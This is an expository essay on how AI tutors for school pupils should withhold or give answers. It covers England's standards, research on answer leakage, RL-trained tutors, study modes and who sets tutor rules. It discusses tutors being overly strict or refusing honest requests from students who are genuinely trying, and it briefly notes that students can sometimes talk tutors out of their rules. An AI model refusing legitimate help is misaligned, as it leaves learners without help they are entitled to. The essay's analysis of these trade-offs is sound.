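2. *Give a hint.* "Everything after your first line is correct. In the first line, what does the 3 multiply?" Hannah types "the x".
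3. *Give part of a step.* "It multiplies everything in the bracket, so the left side is 3x minus something. Minus what?" Hannah tries "2?"
4. *Show a worked example of a similar problem.* "Here is a different equation, 4(x − 5) = 8. The 4 multiplies both the x and the 5, so 4x − 20 = 8. Add 20 to both sides to get 4x = 28, then divide by 4 to get x = 7. Now try yours again." Hannah correctly writes 3x − 6 = 12, but then takes 6 from the 12 instead of adding it, and gets x = 2.
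5. *Give the full answer.* "The bracket is right now. To undo the minus 6, add 6 to both sides, so 3x = 18 and x = 6. To check, 3 × (6 − 2) = 12."
6. *Set a fresh problem without help.* "Now solve 2(x − 7) = 6. There are no hints for this one." Hannah sends x = 10, which is right.

The opening question gives the tutor a particular mistake to work on. It may also make the tutor less likely to push its own method. *MUSE* (2026), a test of AI tutors on programming problems with several solutions, found that three models supported a student's own correct approach 12 to 20 percentage points more often when they asked about it first. Even after asking, the models did not always support the student's approach, especially when the student's reasoning was wrong.

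The worked example should use the method Hannah's class uses. In *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026), a study of maths tutoring for high-stakes exams, students rejected correct AI solutions that used unfamiliar methods. The last step shows whether Hannah can use the method or has only read it, though solving an equation a minute after seeing a solution is weaker evidence than solving one a week later.

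Each wrong try in the dialogue moves Hannah on a step, so she sees the solution after at most four tries. A tutor needs some rule like this to limit how long it withholds the solution, because a stuck student cannot get there by answering correctly. If she lacks a fact she could not work out, such as what a bracket means, the tutor should tell her at once. If she makes the same mistake twice, another question about it is unlikely to help. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RegulaTutor*, point out that repeated errors alone do not show that a student lacks motivation, or whether she needs the concept explained again, help with the procedure or a prompt to check her reasoning. A worked example is a sensible next step because it can help in all three cases.

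*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a finer scale for two university programming courses, with eight levels from encouragement to a full solution. For each reply, ordinary software separate from the language model uses the student's record to set the highest level allowed. Students who have mastered less can get more help, and the limit falls as they improve, which is one way to build in fading. But only the instructor can unlock the full solution, so a thirteen-year-old working alone in the evening would have no way to see it.

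The steps need changing for subjects without a single right answer. In *What Educational AI Should Refuse To Do* (2026), Paige Towle, an American English teacher, proposes that a tutor should not supply the student's claim, choose the evidence, resolve a useful ambiguity or make the final judgement. Asking whether the fog in a poem might have to do with grief looks like a hint, but it would break the first rule. The tutor could instead show a paragraph about a different poem. Towle adds that withholding an answer "should never mean abandoning a learner".

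### England's standards, clause by clause

England's official rules call for much the same sequence. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets safety standards for AI products in schools, and on 19 January 2026 the department added a part on cognitive development. The same day, in *Education Secretary speech at UK AI for Education Summit*, Bridget Phillipson said that pupils learn when they make a genuine effort before getting help, so AI "must encourage, not spoon feed".

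The standards are guidance, mainly for suppliers. In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Tim Davies (2026) suspected that many tools in schools did not yet meet them. In November 2026 the government began consulting on a certification scheme for educational technology. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that taking part may become a legal requirement if few companies join. Suppliers may therefore soon need to know exactly what each clause requires.

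The department expects products not to give "final answers, full solutions, or complete worked examples by default". "Default" could mean a setting that someone can change, or what the tutor does until the pupil has tried. A setting that pupils can change with one tap protects them very little. It makes more sense to let teachers change it for a particular task and to let pupils see the solution once they have tried the problem.

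The ban on worked examples is the weakest part of the standards. Worked examples help beginners most, but under this clause a tutor could not start a new topic with one unless someone changed the default. The only exception the department names is for reviewing prior knowledge, which helps pupils who have already met the material. Teachers can show worked examples in class, but that doesn't help a pupil who missed the lesson.

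The next clause calls for *progressive disclosure*, which means starting with hints or partial steps and gradually giving more detail. The six steps do this, but so does a button that reveals the whole solution over five presses. The clause works only if the pupil has to do something between hints. The department also expects products to ask for a first step, an explanation or an answer to a smaller question before explaining, which largely solves this problem.

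The department says products should show a full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt", but does not define the phrase. Counting tries is easy to automate, but a pupil could pass by guessing three times. A minimum time would reward waiting, and a minimum length would penalise pupils who write little. A better test is whether the pupil has sent something about this problem that the tutor can respond to. Hannah's 14/3 with its working passes, and so does "I don't know what to do with the 3", because it shows where she is stuck. "idk" does not pass, but the tutor should respond with an easier question rather than a refusal.

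Some universities have tried other conditions:

- At Ashoka University in India, Sunil and Thakkar (2025), in *SocraticAI*, made students write a well-formed question and reflect on their work to get help. They report that students moved from vague requests to breaking problems down within two or three weeks. The same condition could shut out a younger pupil who cannot yet say what confuses her.
- A chatbot for students learning mathematical proof, described in *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025), asked guiding questions first but gave the solution to anyone who kept asking for it. This respects an adult's choice, though a student can get the solution without doing any mathematics.
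- Pisan's software lets the tutor go as far as describing the approach in words when a student shows faulty code and asks for help, even if her record would normally allow less. This does not apply if she is taking an exam or the system has restricted her for her conduct. It seems the best model for schools, because a real attempt can immediately unlock more help.

The department also wants friction, or a teacher's approval, before pupils can switch from coaching to modes where full solutions are easier to get, such as a writing aid. Pupils also work in the evening, when teachers can't approve a switch, so in practice teachers would have to give approval in advance, task by task. Friction could be a short wait or a question about why the pupil wants to switch. There is little evidence for either, but some barrier is still reasonable, because otherwise a pupil could get an algebra solution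 just by telling the tutor she is now doing research.

Finally, products should track and report when pupils offload their thinking. The department lists signs such as pressing a button to reveal a solution, accepting an auto-complete suggestion that fills in most of an answer, and pasting text into an answer box. But pupils also paste their own drafts and translations, or quotations from the book, and a pupil who copies an answer by hand from her phone shows none of these signs.

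As an invented example, suppose pupils hand in 100 answers and a chatbot wrote 20 of them. Pupils pasted 12 of the chatbot answers and retyped the other 8. They also pasted 12 of the 80 answers they wrote themselves. Half of the 24 pasted answers are then honest, and a teacher who looks only for pasting misses 8 of the 20 chatbot answers. Pasting may be a reason to ask a pupil to explain her answer, but it is poor evidence of offloading.

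If the report counts revealed solutions, a pupil who works through all six steps could appear to be offloading, even though the standards allow the worked example and full solution she sees. The report would be more useful if it also recorded what she had tried beforehand and whether she solved the next problem alone. Pupils might also be less willing to ask for help if they know it will be reported. One student in *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* valued AI help because it avoided the awkwardness of raising a hand in class.

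Many of these questions are still open. In autumn 2026, the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* asked the public for imagined products that meet the standards, fail them or are hard to classify. The submissions were for a guide the university was preparing with the department.

### When to relax the rules

The department allows exceptions "in specific cases" but names only one. Others follow from the reason for withholding help, which is to have students do the work the task is meant to give them practice in. A tutor can freely give any help that doesn't do that work for them.

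For a pupil with dyslexia, the tutor can read the question aloud, put it in plainer words and accept dictated or pasted answers, while leaving the algebra to her. A pupil who struggles to hold several steps in mind may need earlier steps to stay on the screen and a worked example after the first failed try. The school should set these adjustments up once, so that pupils don't have to explain a disability to the tutor every evening. The standards also refer to schools' duties under equality law, which support such adjustments.

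A pupil who is still learning English may fail a word problem because she does not know what "twice as many" means. The tutor should translate the phrase at once and let her answer in her first language. In an English lesson the same translation might do the exercise for her, so the exception has to depend on the subject.

When pupils revise something they already know, a full solution can be a quick reminder, and a long series of questions wastes time. But pupils who have been taught a topic may not know it, so the tutor could ask them to solve one problem without help and relax the rules if they get it right.

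Rules for giving help are hardest to set near deadlines. In *Do AI course tutors scaffold learning or smooth away the struggle?*, Cardoso-Silva (2026) found that use of his course tutor at the London School of Economics clustered around coursework deadlines, though only 47 of 103 students shared their chat records. If a tutor gives out solutions whenever a deadline is close, students have a reason to start late. If it never gives them out, a student with one problem left late at night will probably copy the answer from somewhere else. A fair compromise near a deadline is to show the solution after one attempt instead of four, and to bring back a similar problem the next day. Cardoso-Silva's tutor follows the teaching calendar, so it withholds material the course has not reached, but it gives direct guidance when students need it.

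The tutor should stop questioning a pupil who shows signs of distress. The department expects products to detect these signs, direct the pupil to a person and, where necessary, alert the member of staff responsible for safeguarding. Its list of signs includes sudden increases in requests for help and in night-time use, but an ordinary pupil may show both the night before a test. A pupil who is only frustrated should get a worked example rather than trigger an alert. If it is unclear whether a pupil is distressed or frustrated, the tutor can pause the exercise and ask whether the pupil would like to stop or talk to someone.

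### Making a model keep the rules

Developers can put such rules in the system prompt, or they can train the model further so that it teaches this way by default. A prompt takes little effort to write, and anyone can read and change it. It works best when it covers particular situations. "After two wrong tries at the same step, show a worked example of a different problem" leaves much less open to interpretation than "be Socratic".

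Researchers check whether tutors keep to such rules by counting *answer leakage*, which means giving away something the student should have worked out, but their definitions differ. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) counts writing "20 + 4" for 2 × 12 as leakage. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) used a model to judge whether the tutor had revealed too much too early, although the tutor's instructions told it never to reveal the answer. Only the "too early" test makes sense for a tutor that gives solutions at the fifth step.

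AI tutors that are prompted to teach give away fewer solutions than they used to. *Can AI be a Teaching Partner?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, prompted to teach by asking questions, never gave a full immediate solution, and that Gemini gave one in 1.3% of cases. Tutors are less consistent in real use. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) examined the tutor's last reply in 379 conversations with cybersecurity students. Nearly three-quarters of these replies gave direction or partial support, but some gave solutions, and similar questions sometimes got a solution and sometimes only guidance.

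In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur (who introduced productive failure) and Sachan (2026) compared prompted and trained tutors over whole conversations. Each model tutored a simulated student, also a small language model, on 494 maths problems. The researchers trained their own tutors, called Eduardo. The table shows the share of conversations in which each model gave the student the solution.

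| Model | Kind | Solutions handed over |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Leading commercial model | 5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Leading commercial model | 7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Open model | 9% |
| Eduardo-27B | Qwen3.8-27B after training to teach | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Older, smaller open model | 93% |
| Qwen3-14B | Older open model | 98% |
| Eduardo-14B | Qwen3-14B after training to teach | 32% |

A school that buys a cheap tutor running on an old model could get one that nearly always gives students the answer. Training greatly reduced how often the worse model gave away answers, but it did not change how often the better one did.

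Eduardo's training uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many replies and its developers adjust it towards those that score well. The simulated student first attempts a problem. The tutor then teaches it a similar one, and the student tries the first problem again with the tutor's messages hidden, so it can use only its own writing. The score is the student's improvement divided by the largest improvement possible. If the student solved 40% of attempts before and 70% after, the score is (0.7 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 0.5. If the tutor makes a factual mistake or hands over the solution, the conversation gets a penalty instead of this score.

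Without that penalty, the smallest Eduardo model gave away solutions in 61% of conversations instead of 31%, but the simulated student improved about equally. Macina and colleagues conclude that rewarding learning isn't enough to stop a tutor from giving answers. The finding comes from one training run with a language model playing the student, so it is weak evidence on whether withholding answers helps children.

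Training can also remove good habits. In a separate test, the trained model asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often as before, but it stopped setting them independent work. Each training conversation covered only one problem, so the model was never rewarded for setting another for the student to do alone. Hannah's sixth step would have disappeared in the same way. The developer could use ordinary software to set the fresh problem, since that doesn't depend on the model's habits.

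Strong models may need only a good prompt to tutor well. When Macina and colleagues described good tutoring in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.8's score for pressing students to reason rose from 0.48 to 0.92, while the trained model's rose from 0.44 to 0.67. The prompt included the test's own criteria, so ordinary prompts will probably do less well.

Some developers add a check outside the tutor's own model. In Pisan's system, a second model compares risky drafts with the help allowed and sends them back for rewriting if they reveal too much. The system met its targets in tests with scripted students, but Pisan has not yet measured whether real students learn more. Even with such checks, students can sometimes get tutors to break their rules.

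A low leakage rate does not show that a tutor teaches well. One small model in the Swiss comparison leaked in only 17% of conversations, largely because 70% of its messages to students were empty. To avoid rewarding this kind of failure, *PEARL* (2026), which trains another tutor, gives no credit for incomplete tutoring. Lee and colleagues argue more generally that changes in how much help students get and improvements in their learning need to be tested separately.

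### What strictness costs

Even if the rules work perfectly, students may dislike the tutor enough to stop using it. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), Eastwood, Denny and colleagues randomly assigned 132 students on an introductory programming course at the University of Florida to one of four versions of a tutor. Two versions could only ask questions. The other two gave short, direct explanations but no complete solutions. In each pair, one version had access to the problem and the student's code, and the other had only the chat.

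Students rated the questioning tutor with full access lowest for helping them complete the tasks, at 3.5 out of 5, compared with 4.1 to 4.3 for the others. This is surprising, since more information should make for better questions. Perhaps students found questions more annoying when the tutor plainly had access to the code. One student called it "super rigid". The questioning tutor without access to the code received about eleven messages per problem, compared with four or five for the other versions.

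Seven of the 30 students with the lowest-rated tutor (23%) also used another chatbot, compared with 9% to 15% in the other groups. A difference this size could easily be due to chance, but the researchers left out students who never used the tutor, and some of those may have used ChatGPT instead.

The exam losses in the Turkish trial, 5.4 points with the unrestricted chatbot and 0.4 with the restricted tutor, give a rough idea of how much students could lose by leaving a tutor. If 9% of a class abandons a moderate tutor for an unrestricted chatbot, the average loss is 0.91 × 0.4 + 0.09 × 5.4, or about 0.85 points. If 23% abandons a strict one, it is about 1.55. To match the moderate tutor's class average, the strict tutor would have to teach those who stay about 0.9 points more. These figures combine data from American adults and Turkish teenagers, so they show only that a modest number of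 students leaving can cancel out a modest benefit.

In the Eedi trial, one tutor who supervised LearnLM said pupils often got frustrated with its questions and lost all interest in the problem, "so it was a case of overriding it". Pisan treats refusing honest requests as a failure that should be measured, and allows the checking model to send back no more than 5% of replies to students who are genuinely trying. Schools could ask suppliers for this percentage as well as the leakage rate, since a supplier can easily improve either one by making the other worse.

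The Florida study also suggests that asking only questions annoys students more than withholding the solution does. The direct tutors withheld complete solutions too, and students rated them higher. That is a reason to tell Hannah at the third step that the 3 multiplies everything in the bracket, instead of asking a third question and hoping she guesses it.

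## Who should set the tutor's rules

Whoever writes the tutor's rules decides whether it tells Hannah what the 3 multiplies or asks her a third question. That could be an engineer at the company, a civil servant, an administrator at her school or her maths teacher. Many people would choose the teacher, and companies say they agree. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says "educators should remain in control of AI experiences in classrooms". But "control" can mean writing the rules or only being able to turn the tutor off, so it matters why teachers should have it.

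### The argument for the teacher

The usual argument runs like this:

1. Teachers know the student and the lesson.
2. They answer for the student's welfare.
3. They can judge when struggling with a problem is useful.
4. Students and parents can challenge a teacher's decision more easily than a company's default.
5. So teachers should configure AI tutors and oversee their use.

Hannah's teacher knows things that the company doesn't, such as that the class started brackets on Tuesday, that the worksheet is for practice and that Hannah missed a lesson. But a maths teacher can have 150 pupils, so she may know less about Hannah's algebra than a program that has marked every answer since September, which might better predict which steps Hannah will get wrong. The teacher's knowledge is therefore a good reason for her to decide what a task is for and which method the tutor should use. It is a weaker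 reason for her to decide how many hints come before a worked example, because the company can compare thousands of students.

A teacher who leaves a child struggling for a term has to explain it to the parents and the head, and it would be unfair to hold her responsible for a tutor she cannot adjust. Letting her adjust it would solve that problem, but legislators could also solve it by making the company answerable for the tutor. The teacher is also less responsible for how Hannah uses the tutor at nine in the evening, when her parents are in charge.

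The evidence that teachers judge struggle well comes from people who were watching pupils work. Poh's teachers held back precise help while watching their learners, and a human tutor in the Eedi trial overrode LearnLM on seeing pupils lose interest. A teacher who configures a chatbot in advance has to predict how pupils will struggle, which is harder. Researchers have also predicted badly, since neither the compulsory wait in Berlin nor the mastery rule in Tennessee had the benefit they expected. The evidence therefore supports letting teachers step in more than it supports having them write all the rules in advance.

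The most convincing of the four reasons is that students and parents can challenge a teacher's rules, because this doesn't require teachers to be especially wise. Hannah can ask on Thursday why the tutor wouldn't answer her, and her teacher can change the setting by Friday. If the teacher refuses, Hannah's parents can go to the head. A company can change a default too, but it usually does so for everyone at once, and no one there has to give Hannah a reason. However, she can only challenge a rule she knows about, and she may not want to argue with the person who marks her work.

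### Study modes and who can switch them off

Companies have already made many of these decisions. OpenAI offers a *study mode* in ChatGPT, in which the chatbot asks questions and explains in steps, although it may sometimes give a direct answer. According to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, a student with an ordinary account turns it on by typing "@study" and off by deleting the word. In some school-managed accounts, an administrator can require study mode, and students cannot turn it off.

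OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 and automatically moves users into it if it believes they are under 18. This version is available only on personal accounts, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*. Study mode is off by default, according to Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen*. If the system detects that a teenager is trying to have it do their homework, it suggests study mode, but the teenager can ignore the suggestion. Parents who link their account to their child's can set Study hours, during which every new chat starts in study mode, but the child can still turn it off in any chat.

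Parents have firmer control over other features than over study mode. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that turning off most settings hides or blocks the feature, whereas the study mode setting only determines how new chats begin. A parent can remove the image generator or block ChatGPT entirely during Quiet hours, but cannot keep study mode on. This freedom is reasonable for a seventeen-year-old, but a thirteen-year-old gets it too. If Hannah uses her own account, the chatbot withholds answers only for as long as she wants it to.

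OpenAI has a commercial reason to let teenagers choose, since some would turn to another chatbot if it didn't, as some of the Florida programming students did. But OpenAI may have chosen the default for other reasons.

Companies also gain when people use their products, and this can influence the settings they choose. Engadget reports that ChatGPT for Teens lets OpenAI train future models on teenagers' conversations by default. In some regions, it also draws on past conversations by default. Josh Golin, who directs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Engadget that memory is among ChatGPT's "most attachment-driving design features". OpenAI has also added break reminders and Quiet hours, which presumably reduce use, so profit does not explain every decision, but it is still a reason not to give companies the final say.

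Many schools use Google Classroom to set homework. From 10 August 2026, Google made its chatbot, Gemini, available there to students of all ages whose administrators allow them to use it (Google, 2026). Students can point at an assignment that is due soon and choose "Learn with Gemini" to get guided help, flashcards or a practice quiz based on the class material. For this kind of schoolwork, Google had already introduced Guided Learning, which is meant to show students how to reach an answer rather than simply provide it (Google, 2025).

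The teacher supplies the assignment and the materials, but the school's administrator controls access to Gemini, according to Google's *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom*. Access is on by default, though it stays off for students if the school had already turned it off. The administrator sets it for groups of users, not for individual assignments, so the setting doesn't suit Hannah's teacher if she wants help available on Tuesday's worksheet but not on Thursday's.

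### What the EU's rules cover

Governments can set minimum protections for every child, including those whose schools never consider the issue. The European Union's AI Act does this partly through a *high-risk* category, for systems that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers have to meet requirements on accuracy, risk and human oversight. In education, the category covers systems that decide on admission, evaluate what students have learned, assess what level of education they should get, or monitor for cheating. These systems are included because they can affect a person's ability to earn a living, according to the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*.

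Most AI tutors are not high-risk, at least under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The draft separates *formative* evaluation, which helps a student improve, from *summative* evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification. Only summative evaluation makes a system high-risk under the heading of evaluating learning.

| Use of the AI system | High-risk in the draft? |
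|---|---|
| Gives personal feedback and guidance during practice | No |
| Adjusts the difficulty of exercises | No |
| Supports informal learning by choice, with no recognised certificate | No |
| Marks quizzes that count towards a final grade | Yes |
| Writes end-of-unit reports that a teacher uses in grading | Yes |
| Recommends a beginner, intermediate or advanced class | Yes |

A company cannot avoid the category just by having a teacher approve the results. The European Commission classifies a system by its intended purpose, which human involvement doesn't change. This is sensible, because a busy teacher may accept a recommended grade without much thought.

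Some tutors will be hard to classify. A program that gives Hannah easier equations is not high-risk, but one that determines which course or module she takes next may be. Many tutors do something in between, such as moving a pupil into a remedial unit. Classification also depends on the provider's stated purpose. If a company sells a tutor only for practice and a teacher then uses its reports in grading, she is using it for a purpose the high-risk category was meant to cover.

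These rules also won't apply for some time. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems in education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the guidelines are a draft with no timetable for adoption. They won't be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act. The Commission has also revised its ethics guidelines for teachers and school leaders to cover chatbots, but these aren't binding either, according to Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*.

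Even when the duties apply, the high-risk category will not determine how much help Hannah gets, because it covers decisions made about students, and withholding answers is part of teaching them. England's standards do deal with teaching. If every supplier has to follow a national rule, none of them loses customers to a rival that gives more help, which is an advantage no single company or school can provide. But the people who write the rule cannot see the lesson, as England's restriction on worked examples shows.

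### South Korea and Estonia

In March 2025 South Korea's national government introduced digital textbooks that used AI to adapt exercises to each pupil, beginning with maths, English and computing in a few year groups. It had planned to make them compulsory, but after teachers and parents objected it let schools choose for the first year, and only about a third adopted them. Critics complained of technical faults, extra work for teachers and more screen time. In August 2025, after a change of government, the National Assembly removed their legal status as textbooks, making them optional extra material.

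Estonia began a national programme called AI Leap in the same year. It planned to give about 20,000 upper-secondary students access to AI tools and to train about 3,000 of their teachers. The state negotiated with AI companies on behalf of its schools, since even a small country has more bargaining power than a single head teacher.

The two countries differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, and politics had a lot to do with South Korea's retreat. But South Korea's case shows that a ministry can buy the software and write the law and still depend on teachers' willingness to use it. That is a practical reason to give teachers some authority, whether or not they have the best judgement.

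### What pupils and parents want

Pupils have the most to lose from bad rules, and they notice problems that adults overlook. A pupil in Tennessee, for example, objected to redoing a question already marked wrong, in an exercise that no one at the company or the school had to do.

Connected by Data, a British organisation that campaigns for people to have a say in how others use data, consulted pupils about AI in discussions called "GenAI in Education: Have Your Say". The pupils raised the idea of a "schools mode", and Davies, who works there, sees it reflected in England's rule against AI tools giving final answers by default. The pupils also wanted proof that tools were safe, accurate and fair before schools used them. They expected the government to provide it but wanted a part in the decision themselves.

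This supports the case for a strict tutor, because it suggests that some pupils, like some of the chess players, would choose restrictions. But pupils may want something different once they are stuck than they did in a discussion, as with the German ninth-graders. The pupils in a consultation also can't consent on Hannah's behalf. Their support makes a rule more legitimate, as a vote would, but the rule still restricts pupils who disagree.

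Davies suggests that students and the government should help decide whether a tool is ready, and that they should ask whether it adds to the kind of education that students and teachers value. This goes further than a safety check, because an accurate and safe tutor could still make homework lonelier, and pupils would probably notice that first.

Pupils disagree about what is allowed. Oxford University Press' *New research shows teenagers are divided over AI use for schoolwork* reports that 44% of the UK teenagers surveyed thought it was cheating to have AI complete all of their homework. Almost one in five thought that even asking it for tips was cheating. Only 15% said they had been given enough guidance. National rules for suppliers won't help much with this, because pupils need to know what is allowed on each task, and their teacher is the person who can tell them.

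Parents have authority that doesn't come from the school. They decide what their child does at home, and they have a strong claim to decide what happens to her data. Their claim to set the tutor's teaching rules is weaker, because parents don't normally choose the homework and a class of thirty could easily have parents who want opposite things. They can reasonably expect to see the rules and object to them. They should be able to ask for an exception, for example when their child spends two hours a night on a twenty-minute task.

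Some parents would prefer uniformity to having a say themselves. The Department for Education commissioned discussions with 108 parents and pupils in three places in England. Participants wanted people to oversee AI so that it did not displace teachers, but they also wanted tools to meet the same standard in every school so that inequalities did not grow. These wishes are in tension because the more freedom each teacher has, the more the tutor will vary from class to class.

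### Teachers as developers

Some people want teachers to do more than adjust a product. Marit MacArthur (2026) argues that schools should insist that teachers lead the development of AI tools. The chapter, *Commercial Generative AI Is a Good Idea for Teaching Writing!*, takes its title from the idea it rejects. MacArthur teaches at the University of California, Davis, and writes mainly about university students.

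Part of the argument is about money. Commercial chatbots are expensive, their makers profit from records of how students use them, and administrators sometimes buy them without asking teachers, as California State University did in February 2025 when it signed a $16.9 million contract for ChatGPT. The rest is about learning. Engineers who are good at writing may have forgotten how they learned, so the advice they build into a chatbot can be too hard for beginners to use. Students are unaware of the gaps in their knowledge, so they have difficulty asking a chatbot the right question and judging its reply, both of which a teacher can do.

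MacArthur describes three teacher-led tools. In 2023, a programming course at UC Davis let students use ChatGPT for homework, and an unusual number then did badly in the exams. Ty Feng, a teaching assistant, built a tutor that instructors oversee and that is based on their own materials. With MyEssayFeedback, teachers write and revise the prompts that produce comments on students' drafts. PapyrusAI, from UC Irvine, has a library of prompts that instructors can change. It costs about $1 per user per month, and both universities and some California schools use it.

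The argument about judging replies is strong and applies even more to children. The claim that teachers will build better tutors has less support, since MacArthur doesn't compare how much students learn from the two kinds of tool and openly co-leads a project testing MyEssayFeedback. All three tools run on OpenAI's models. Teachers control the prompts, and in some cases the data, but the company still trains the model, so "teacher-led" describes only part of the product. That part matters a great deal, as the two chatbots in the Turkish trial showed.

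### Objections to teacher control

Teachers differ widely in how well they understand chatbots. In *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy*, Hossain, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 67 studies and describe a "GenAI literacy lag", in which the tools reach classrooms faster than teachers learn to use them. They warn that a teacher who doesn't understand how a tool shapes its output "is mediated by it", meaning that she may think she is directing the tutor when its tendencies are shaping her lesson. To address this, they propose a theoretical framework for training teachers, which they haven't yet tested in schools.

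Schools can also avoid a decision by leaving everything to teachers. *Ready or not*, a report by New Zealand's school evaluation agency, the Education Review Office, puts about three in four schools in its "unplanned" category. Only a third of school leaders reported a policy on students' use of AI for learning, so many relied on individual teachers to set expectations. Those teachers have control in a sense, but no one has helped them use it.

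If most teachers never change the settings, whoever wrote the default has set the rules for most pupils. A good default therefore matters more than the freedom to change it. That is a reason for public bodies to review defaults, but it isn't an argument against letting teachers improve on them. Teachers would vary in how well they write tutor rules, but they also vary in how well they set homework, and schools still let them set it. Schools share good worksheets, and a department could share good tutor rules in the same way.

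Workload is harder to solve. Suppose a teacher sets twelve pieces of homework a week across her classes. Spending five minutes on the tutor's settings for each would take an hour, and spending two minutes reading each of 150 pupils' chats would take another five. The tutor would then have made her job harder. She could realistically check the settings for unusual tasks and read a few chats a week. Anyone who promises parents that teachers "oversee" a tutor should say whether they mean full checks or occasional ones.

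Personal bias is another worry. A teacher might give a strict tutor to pupils she considers lazy and a lenient one to pupils she considers weak. If she has underestimated a pupil, that pupil will get more solutions and less practice, which will seem to prove her right. A company's default settings treat everyone alike, which avoids favouritism but misses the adjustments that a pupil with dyslexia needs. A reasonable safeguard would be to apply each setting to the whole class unless the teacher records a reason for an exception, and to let pupils see their own settings. Because the settings are written down, bias in them is easier to find than bias in whom a teacher chooses to help.

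The last objection is that teachers' control is only nominal when someone else builds the product. A company can update the model in the middle of term, and the tutor may then respond differently to the same instructions. Molenaar, Baten and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence and Education*, describe a six-level scale that can help in judging how much control teachers have left. At the first level, the teacher does everything. At the second, software only informs the teacher. It takes over one kind of decision at the third, such as choosing the next exercise, and several kinds at the fourth. At the fifth, the AI steers most of the learning and the teacher steps in for particular tasks. At the sixth, the AI works with no human control. Molenaar and colleagues do not think schools should aim for the top level.

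On this scale, a tutor that helps Hannah at home is near the top, since no teacher is involved while she uses it. But Hossain and colleagues draw on the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who argues that automation and human control are separate dimensions, so a system can have a lot of both. A washing machine does all the washing, but its owner chooses the programme and can stop it. A teacher could have similar control over a tutor if she could read its full instructions, change them, see what it told her pupils and stop using it. The company should also have to tell her before it changes the model. Without most of these conditions, the objection is correct and she has control in name only. A school can ask for them when it buys the tutor, which is much easier than asking afterwards.

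### Dividing the decisions

No single group needs to set all the rules. Some rules apply to every child in every lesson, for the same reasons. For example, a tutor should not pretend to be human or use a child's messages in ways her family hasn't agreed to, and it should direct a distressed child to a person. Legislators and regulators can set these limits without knowing the details of a lesson, and no teacher should be able to remove them. Other rules, such as when to show a worked example, depend on what the class is doing, so teachers should be able to adjust them.

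Suppose a national standard tells suppliers to withhold worked examples by default, Hannah's school requires a study mode for all pupils, and her teacher wants the tutor to begin a new topic with three worked examples. The evidence on beginners supports the teacher's plan. The national rule is only a default, and the school's rule is meant to stop pupils copying their homework, which the plan doesn't encourage, so the school should allow the exception for that topic. ChatGPT's study mode may allow it too, because one of OpenAI's sample requests asks for a worked example followed by a similar problem to try. But if the product can't make an exception for a single task, the school's rule will apply even where it shouldn't, so the school should check this before requiring study mode.

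If a teacher wants the tutor never to show a solution, however many times a pupil tries, the school should overrule her, because some pupils have no one else to ask and she wouldn't be there to see them struggle. So teachers need limits on how strict they can make the tutor, as well as on how generous.

Students should also have a share in the decisions, and it should grow as they get older. A younger pupil might only be able to flag a rule that seems wrong, and her teacher would get the message the next morning. An older pupil could choose her own settings for revision. If many pupils flag the same rule, the school should reconsider it and tell them what it decided.

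This arrangement covers only the tutor the school provides. If Hannah opens ChatGPT on her own account, her teacher has no say, her parents can decide how each chat starts, and Hannah decides what happens after that.

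## How teachers set up, test and supervise a tutor

When a school lets its teachers set the rules for an AI tutor, each teacher has to turn a lesson plan into instructions for a language model. To make a tutor for Tuesday's worksheet on brackets, Hannah's maths teacher would state its purpose, write its rules, attach her materials, choose a model, test the tutor by using it as a pupil would, revise it, and then supervise it in class.

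### Setting up one lesson

"Help pupils with algebra" is a weak purpose for a tutor, because almost any reply about algebra would fit it. A better one names the task and what the pupil should have done by the end. In *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,479 conversations between 878 American school students and tutors that 16 teachers had set up. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the tool. Most conversations stayed on the task, but 38% demanded less thinking than the teacher intended. The shortfall was smaller when the teacher's prompt included a *finish line*, a statement of what the student must produce before the conversation ends. Teachers chose their own prompts, so those who wrote finish lines may also have run better lessons, but adding one takes only a sentence.

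Teachers' rules against giving direct answers cut the share of conversations in which the tutor gave a final answer by a modest 8.5 percentage points. The effect may have been small because the tool's system prompt, written by education researchers, already favoured guidance over answers.

Hannah's teacher might write this:

| Box | What she enters |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Help the class solve equations with one bracket, such as 3(x − 2) = 12, on Tuesday's worksheet. |
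| Finish line | The pupil solves one new equation without hints and checks the answer by substitution. |
| Rules | Ask for the pupil's working first. If the pupil does not know what a bracket means, explain it at once. After two wrong tries at the same step, show a worked example of a different equation. After four wrong tries in all, show the full solution, then set a new equation. Accept any correct method. Once the pupil reaches the finish line, end the chat. If a pupil asks, say that you are a computer program. |
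| Tone | Short, friendly sentences, with one question at a time and no emojis. |
| Materials | The worksheet, its answers and the three mistakes this class makes most often. |

The rules are a shortened form of the stepwise help sequence, and a colleague could check most of them just by reading a conversation.

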